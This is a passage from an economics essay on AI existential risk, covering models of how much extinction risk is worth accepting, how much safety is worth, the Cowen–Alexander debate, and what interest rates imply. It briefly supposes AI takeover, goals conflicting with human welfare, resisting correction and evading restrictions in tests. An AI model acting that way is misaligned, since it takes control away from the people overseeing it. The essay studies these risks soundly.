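Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster growth against a one-time chance of extinction when society adopts advanced AI. The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. He measures well-being with a standard utility function:

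u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), which becomes ū + log c when γ = 1

Here *c* is yearly consumption per person, in units where today's American average is 1, and γ measures how quickly the returns to income diminish. At γ = 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling, ū, as consumption grows.

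Jones counts death as zero well-being and chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, since American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. At γ = 2, well-being today is then 6 and its upper limit is 7. Extra income could therefore raise the average American's well-being by at most a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

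The highest risk worth accepting is:

cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Welfare is the discounted sum of everyone's future well-being. At γ = 2, it is 325 per person with ordinary growth of 2% and 341.7 with growth of 10%, so the cut-off is 4.9%. The table also includes results for growth of 2.5% and 30%, calculated with Jones's formula and his other assumptions.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
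|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% growth | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% growth | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 2.5% growth and half the death rate | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

Faster growth justifies more risk because there is more to gain. Someone with γ = 2 who accepts Cowen's 2.5% forecast should refuse AI that carries more than a 0.8% chance of extinction, while someone who expects 30% growth could accept up to 6%. People who forecast slow growth but are still calm about AI must therefore think the risk is very small or expect AI to bring something besides income.

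Longer life could be that benefit. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the cut-offs at γ = 2 and 3 rise above 25%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. The growth forecast then hardly matters, which is relevant to Cowen because he expects slow growth but large medical gains. But Jones assumes the death rate falls immediately. If it fell only after 40 years, the cut-off with 2.5% growth and γ = 2 would be about 14%.

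Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the extinction risk that society should accept. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls, because extinction destroys more of what people value. In the infinite-consumption case at γ = 2, Jones's lower discount rate cuts it from 7.1% to 3.1%, and with no discounting it falls to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, since all future generations would live longer too. The 91% depends on a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once deaths fall. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%.

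Whether the risk is worth taking depends on income as well as values. In another version of the model, AI brings 10% growth and a 2% risk of extinction for every year that society uses it. Using it makes sense only while a year of life is worth less than five times a year's consumption. For the average American the figure is six, so society shouldn't start. At γ = 2, the figure is 2.5 for someone with half the average American's consumption, so that person would want to go ahead. If the yearly risk is 1% instead, a society with logarithmic utility should use AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one in three risk of extinction.

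Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people would consider extinction worse. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. In a post written for effective altruists, Tom Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that some pause is best in certain cases.

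### What safety is worth

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that companies will build AI regardless and asked what society should pay to make it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In the paper's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of the possible reduction. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

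That figure counts only people now alive. Including an equal number of future people raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

People with the same values can still disagree enormously about how much to spend if their forecasts of the risk differ. Under the main case's other assumptions, spending nothing is best if the risk is below about 0.24%, while a 20% risk would justify spending about 46% of GDP. In the 2023 study of sceptics and worriers, the sceptics' median estimate ended at 0.12% and the worriers' at 20%. Those estimates ran to 2100, so they don't fit a ten-year model exactly, but the gap is wide enough to explain why one side wants drastic action and the other doesn't.

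### Growiec and Prettner's stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability of catastrophe into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The four probabilities are that AI develops the ability to outperform people at every economically valuable task (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), and that an AI that starts with good goals can't correct them when they later prove harmful (p₄). If each is 50%, the probability of doom is 19%.

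Growiec and Prettner also assume that growth can explode only after an AI takeover, because human decisions would otherwise be the bottleneck. If they are right, anyone who forecasts explosive growth is also forecasting that people will lose control. Erdil and Besiroglu would presumably reject that assumption, since they expect explosive growth without sharing the usual fears about alignment.

In their preferred case, AI brings 30% growth, society discounts the future at 3% a year, and γ is 1.5. Society should then accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. The cut-off rises to 45% with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and falls to about 0.001% at γ = 2.

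These cut-offs are far below Jones's for sharply diminishing returns, mainly because Growiec and Prettner assume that people are already almost as well off as they can be. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, so if average consumption is $47,000 a year, subsistence is one dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, well-being today is then 99.5% of its maximum. If subsistence were $500 a year, the cut-off would be about 6% instead of 0.28%.

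Their estimate of what safety is worth is less sensitive to this assumption. With logarithmic utility, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With subsistence at $500, it would still give up about 77%. These figures are the most that complete safety would be worth, and research may not achieve it at any price.

Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, read the first version of the paper as an argument for stopping AI. He objected that its conclusions depend on unprovable assumptions about risk and the value of the future. The cut-offs support this objection, since moving γ from 1 to 2 lowers the tolerable risk from 45% to 0.001%. But uncertainty about γ doesn't justify choosing the value that permits the most risk. He also thought the paper too dismissive of climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, which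 AI might help to prevent. In their 2026 revision, Growiec and Prettner reply that those risks are several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from AI. Their reply assumes that the danger from AI is large, which Pethokoukis disputes.

Pethokoukis's deepest objection is factual. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Growiec and Prettner's argument requires only that an AI's objectives conflict with people's, not that the AI be conscious or hostile. They cite Field (2025), which found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People who share the same values and growth forecasts can still disagree about which way AI will behave. Pethokoukis himself thinks a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be justified.

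### What the two camps value

Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) is evidence against explaining the split over AI risk by values alone. He argues that the well-being of people in the distant future should count almost as much as that of people alive now. He rejects discounting lives at rates such as 5% a year, which would make one life today outweigh 131 lives a century from now. The Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* also discusses what the book says about human rights and uncertainty about the effects of our actions.

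Like Cowen, many people who fear AI, including MacAskill, give great weight to the distant future. They infer that preventing extinction should come first, while Cowen infers that society should pursue the highest sustainable growth that respects human rights, because the gains compound. But growth stops compounding if humanity dies out, so someone with Cowen's values who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction would have a strong reason to prioritize safety. Their shared concern for the distant future therefore can't explain why MacAskill is more worried about AI than Cowen is.

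People can also support much more safety spending without valuing the distant future at all. Jones's 15.8% figure is based only on benefits to people now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on reducing catastrophic risks.

Other values could still divide the camps. One is tolerance of risk, as the cut-offs show, and another is liberty. In the EconTalk podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen said that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to lower a risk that is far from certain. Someone could accept a worrier's estimate of the danger and still reject licences for training AI models, as Crawford does.

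Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends on whose lives count. If AI would halve a death rate of 1%, postponing it for a year would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5% of the population. For someone who cares only about people now alive, and ignores the lost income, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. For someone who also counts future people equal to nine times today's population, the threshold falls to 0.05 points.

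### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

A standard of proof is a rule about how much evidence a claim needs before people should act on it. Cowen set out a demanding one in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023 and reprinted by The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of the changes ahead, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He concluded that every specific scenario is unlikely and that "radical agnosticism is the correct response". He added that destruction is easier to describe than how a society holds together, so people who keep arguing about the future from first principles become too pessimistic.

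The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty doesn't make a danger safe. He mocked Cowen's passages about how little anyone can predict by adding the conclusion that everything will therefore be fine.

Alexander is right about the logic. If 100 possible futures each have a 1% probability and ten of them end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, even though each future is unlikely. Cowen's warning about pessimism gives good reason to suspect that worriers count too many catastrophic futures, but it doesn't establish how many there are. His historical examples provide some evidence, since earlier inventions brought great benefits and humanity survived them all. However, the historical record could not include human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

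Some predictions about new technologies are easier than others. In the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, one participant pointed out that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down, even if nobody can foresee the long-term effects of nuclear power. Whether an AI system will resist correction may be a similarly narrow question.

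Cowen's essay has a better argument that doesn't depend on agnosticism. He expects a relatively safe and stable period of American history to end with or without AI, so refusing AI won't preserve it. He also hopes AI will help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. Jones calculates his cut-offs on the assumption that life without AI carries no risk of extinction. If it carried a 5% risk, a society with γ = 2 that expected 10% growth from AI could accept a total risk of 9.6% on the AI path, up from 4.9%. But Cowen's argument relies on a forecast about the world without AI, and anyone who applies radical agnosticism consistently should doubt that forecast too. They should also doubt his half-point growth forecast and his belief that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

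### The demand for a published model

Cowen said on EconTalk that people worried about AI risk need to make a more convincing case. He has asked them to publish a formal model, like those of climate scientists and epidemiologists, of how AI would cause a catastrophe, so that other experts can criticise it and test it against data.

Economists have since written formal models, but these don't meet Cowen's demand. Jones calculates how much risk is worth taking and calls the yearly risks in his example "completely made up". Growiec and Prettner describe several ways in which AI could cause extinction, but their probabilities for each step are also guesses. A model would come closer to what Cowen wants if it predicted how often AI systems evade restrictions in tests and how that rate changes as the systems become more capable.

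The demand for a model is reasonable as a way to improve the argument, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to act. Nobody has a tested model showing that very capable AI will be safe, either. Cowen's own reasoning relies on a growth forecast that no formal model produces. He also doesn't think society should wait for a model before doing anything. He supports alignment work and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

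### Whether values shape growth forecasts

People's values might also bias their growth forecasts. Someone who dislikes regulation could readily believe in slow growth because it makes drastic rules seem unnecessary. Someone who works at an AI company could readily believe in explosive growth because it makes the work more important. Forecasts would then match attitudes to risk even though expected speed hadn't caused those attitudes. Cowen suspects something similar, and in his essay he describes almost all the responses to AI he has seen, from optimists and pessimists alike, as "copes".

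A charge of motivated forecasting is hard to test because a motive can explain almost any forecast. Cowen loves growth, yet he predicts that AI will add only half a percentage point to it. A critic could say that he chose a low number to avoid regulation, but the same critic could have called a high number wishful thinking. Cowen has also been writing about slow growth since *The Great Stagnation* in 2011, long before the topic could serve as an argument against AI regulation.

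The growth survey gives one reason to doubt that motives are decisive. Academic economists and AI company staff have different interests, but their median forecasts for growth to 2030 were the same. Forecasts for the more distant future leave more room for wishful thinking, because nobody can check them for decades.

An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could tell half of a group of economists that fast AI-driven growth would strengthen the case for strict regulation, and tell the other half that it would strengthen the case for leaving AI companies alone. They would then ask everyone for a growth forecast. If opponents of regulation gave lower forecasts in the first half than in the second, their values would be influencing their forecasts. Repeating the experiment with real money at stake on the accuracy of each forecast would show whether the effect persists.

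## What market prices say about growth and catastrophe

A market price depends on everyone who trades, not just the people a researcher chose to survey or interview, and traders lose money when they are wrong. Economists therefore often treat prices as pooled forecasts that give the most weight to the richest and most confident investors. If many investors expected AI to make growth explosive or to kill everyone, long-term interest rates should reflect that expectation.

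### The interest-rate argument

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save. Neither does someone who expects to be dead. Both make savings scarcer, so borrowers have to pay more for them. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected powerful AI soon would push up the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, whether they thought AI would enrich humanity or destroy it. They developed the argument that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starting from a standard equation:

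r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is impatience, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another, and is unrelated to the σ in the weak-link model. The yearly chance of extinction adds to ρ because people value future spending less when they might not live to do it.

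Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. If people expect growth of 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If they expect 30%, the rate is 31%. If they expect 1% growth but also a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is about 7%.

Real investors are not certain of any outcome, so the table uses the same assumptions to calculate the interest rate on a ten-year loan under uncertainty. In it, investors expect growth of 1% a year but see some chance that growth will be 30% a year for the whole decade, or that humanity will die out before the borrower repays.

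| Chance that investors give the extreme outcome | Ten-year real rate if they expect explosive growth | Ten-year real rate if they expect extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 9.3% |

The two columns are almost the same because an extra dollar is worth little to someone who has become fourteen times richer and nothing to someone who is dead. In this model, a low interest rate is evidence against both outcomes, but a high one could mean investors expect either.

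Chow and colleagues compared interest rates with professional forecasts for up to 89 countries to test the link with growth. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, Cowen's extra half point of growth would raise rates by only a quarter of a point, which is too little to detect. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in interest-rate changes. Evidence on how the risk of death affects saving comes mostly from studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

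Growth doesn't always raise interest rates, even in theory. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brings wonderful new products, for instance, people may save to buy them. In that case, a low rate would be weak evidence against a boom but still evidence against extinction.

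Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in January 2023. From this, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

### Why real rates have risen

Real rates have risen since then. The yield on ten-year American inflation-protected bonds rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.92% on 16 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). The 30-year Treasury yield, which includes expected inflation, rose from 4.63% in late February 2026 to 5.66% in early October, then fell to 5.30% by 23 November (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). The economist Menzie Chinn showed in September that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February was in real rates (*Is It Real?*, 2026).

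A rate of 2.92% is far below what investors would demand if they were confident of explosive growth. Chow and colleagues fitted a line through past real rates and the growth that followed. On that line, the 1.6% rate implied American growth of 2.6% a year. They warned against taking the line seriously, but extending it to 2.92% gives growth of about 4%, close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

An interest rate of 2.92% doesn't rule out a moderate chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years. That chance could be as high as about 9% if the rate would be 2% without AI, or about 25% if it would be zero. Nobody knows what the rate would be without AI, because many other things affect it.

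Public debt affects interest rates because governments that borrow more compete with other borrowers for savings. Investment in AI affects them too. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argues that firms' demand for capital to use AI will push rates up, and that households expecting higher wages may save less. But firms that borrow to build data centres raise interest rates even if the data centres turn out to be a mistake. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

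Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tried to separate these causes. They studied the natural rate, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its movements in the three days around each of 52 pieces of budget news and 26 releases of AI models. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. Around the AI releases, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on how they estimated it. They call the rise a puzzle. Their data end in September 2025, before the climb of 2026.

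Several causes can also move a price at once. On 16 November 2026, investors sold technology shares and bought government bonds for safety, which lowered yields, but the prospect of higher central-bank rates made bonds less reliable as a safe asset (Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher*, 2026). The week before, inflation data and comments from the Federal Reserve had pushed yields up. Yields could have moved for any of these reasons without anyone changing their forecast of AI progress.

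Even without such shocks, share prices are a poor guide to expected growth. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and if σ is below one the second effect is larger. The profits might also go to an unlisted company, or a government might seize them.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Comparing prices shortly before and after AI news removes some of this confusion. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major model releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

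Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain this by repeating the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. The random dates rarely produced falls as large as the real ones over windows of 15 trading days on each side, though the evidence was weaker over 30. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, expected general AI sooner, and didn't clearly move around the other 13.

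The fall in yields around AI releases is the opposite of what the interest-rate argument implies, since good news about AI should raise yields if investors expect a boom or a catastrophe. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release cut either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is most of America's usual 2%. No survey of economists shows such a drop, so the simplest model is probably wrong.

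Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives. The gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of what they receive and put some of it into safe bonds. Workers who fear for their wages may also save more. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth, because growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

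Whether expectations of AI raise or lower interest rates depends heavily on the model. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025), households compete to get rich before AI arrives because wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. One-year interest rates then rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. In a 2026 model by the same economist, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and interest rates can fall.

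The results also depend on which releases are included. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median open release, and the total effect of open and closed releases is hard to distinguish from zero. Nvidia's share price also showed no clear reaction to the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, which is odd if those releases taught investors much about the future of AI.

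In *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025 version), Andrews and Farboodi show that "doom" and "bliss" affect asset prices identically in their model, because investments stop mattering after either. This is the main limitation of market prices as evidence, and better data would not remove it.

### Cowen's challenge to the worried

Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, has used market prices as evidence that AI won't transform the economy soon. Its post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) publicised Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument in the month they made it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (September 2025) answered "No" and quoted the summary of a study by Andrews and Farboodi. Andrews and Farboodi conclude nearly the opposite, that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection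 to AI. The level of interest rates supports Cowen's view better than their study does.

He also uses markets to test whether people who say they fear AI mean it. If they do, he argues, they should hold investments that would pay off in a disaster, and he suggests contracts that gain value when share prices fall. He regards this as insurance rather than gambling, and has dismissed the usual excuses for not buying it as "first-order wrong".

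Nobody can collect after extinction, as the most common excuse goes, but a catastrophe might arrive in stages, with markets crashing while money was still useful. Investors can price a disaster they might survive. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which shares fell further for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba.

Timing is a better objection. Suppose a contract costs $1,000 and pays $20,000 if share prices crash within a year, and ordinary panics cause such a crash in 3% of years. Someone who also sees a 20% chance of an AI-driven crash in the next 20 years should add only about one percentage point to each year's odds, bringing them to about 4%. The contract then pays about $800 on average, so the buyer should expect to lose about $200. It could still be worth buying as insurance, but only if the payout would be unusually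 valuable after the crash.

AI companies might also make enormous profits, and their share prices might keep rising, until the day one of their systems escaped human control. By then, every contract that worried investors had bought would have expired worthless.

Andrews and Farboodi's work implies a more basic objection. They show that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date doesn't depend on the chance of extinction before then, since extinction would make both worthless. For the same reason, someone choosing between shares and crash insurance can ignore every future in which humanity dies out, so the choice shows only what they expect if humanity survives. Cowen's test can therefore expose someone who predicts a financial collapse or a war without preparing for it, but not someone who fears sudden extinction.

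Fear of extinction should affect how much people save and borrow, but the effect is small unless the danger is large and near. For someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the effective interest rate on a ten-year loan is about one percentage point lower than the stated rate, because they might never have to repay it. That gives them little reason to borrow much more, and banks limit how much they can borrow anyway.

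For people worried about an AI catastrophe, a bet on rising real interest rates would be better than a bet on falling shares. It could pay off as soon as other investors began to expect a boom or a catastrophe, while there was still time to spend the money. Real rates have risen since January 2023, although public debt or ordinary investment may be the cause.

### Yglesias's answer

Yglesias replied to Cowen in September 2026 that people worried about AI believe two things. They think its abilities will accelerate enough to transform the world, and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. Their policy proposals are based on the second belief, but the first matters far more for their investments. Some of the worried people he knows recommend options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises a lot, the opposite of what Cowen suggests.

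An enthusiast who expects AI to transform the world without killing anyone would buy the same options. Yglesias concludes that, for an investor, the opposite of being worried about AI is thinking it's a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing for worried people that their position looks so much like optimism. He also blames the optimists for calling these people "doomers" and then wondering why they don't behave as if the world were doomed.

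Suppose one investor expects AI to triple share prices, a second expects the same but also sees a 20% chance of extinction, and a third thinks AI is a bubble. The first two buy and the third sells. If prices rise, the buyers have outweighed the seller, but no one can tell from the price how many buyers fear extinction.

Markets can help with only half of the speed explanation, because they provide some evidence about how fast change will be but almost none about whether fast change would be safe or fatal. So far, interest rates suggest that few investors are confident of explosive growth within ten years.
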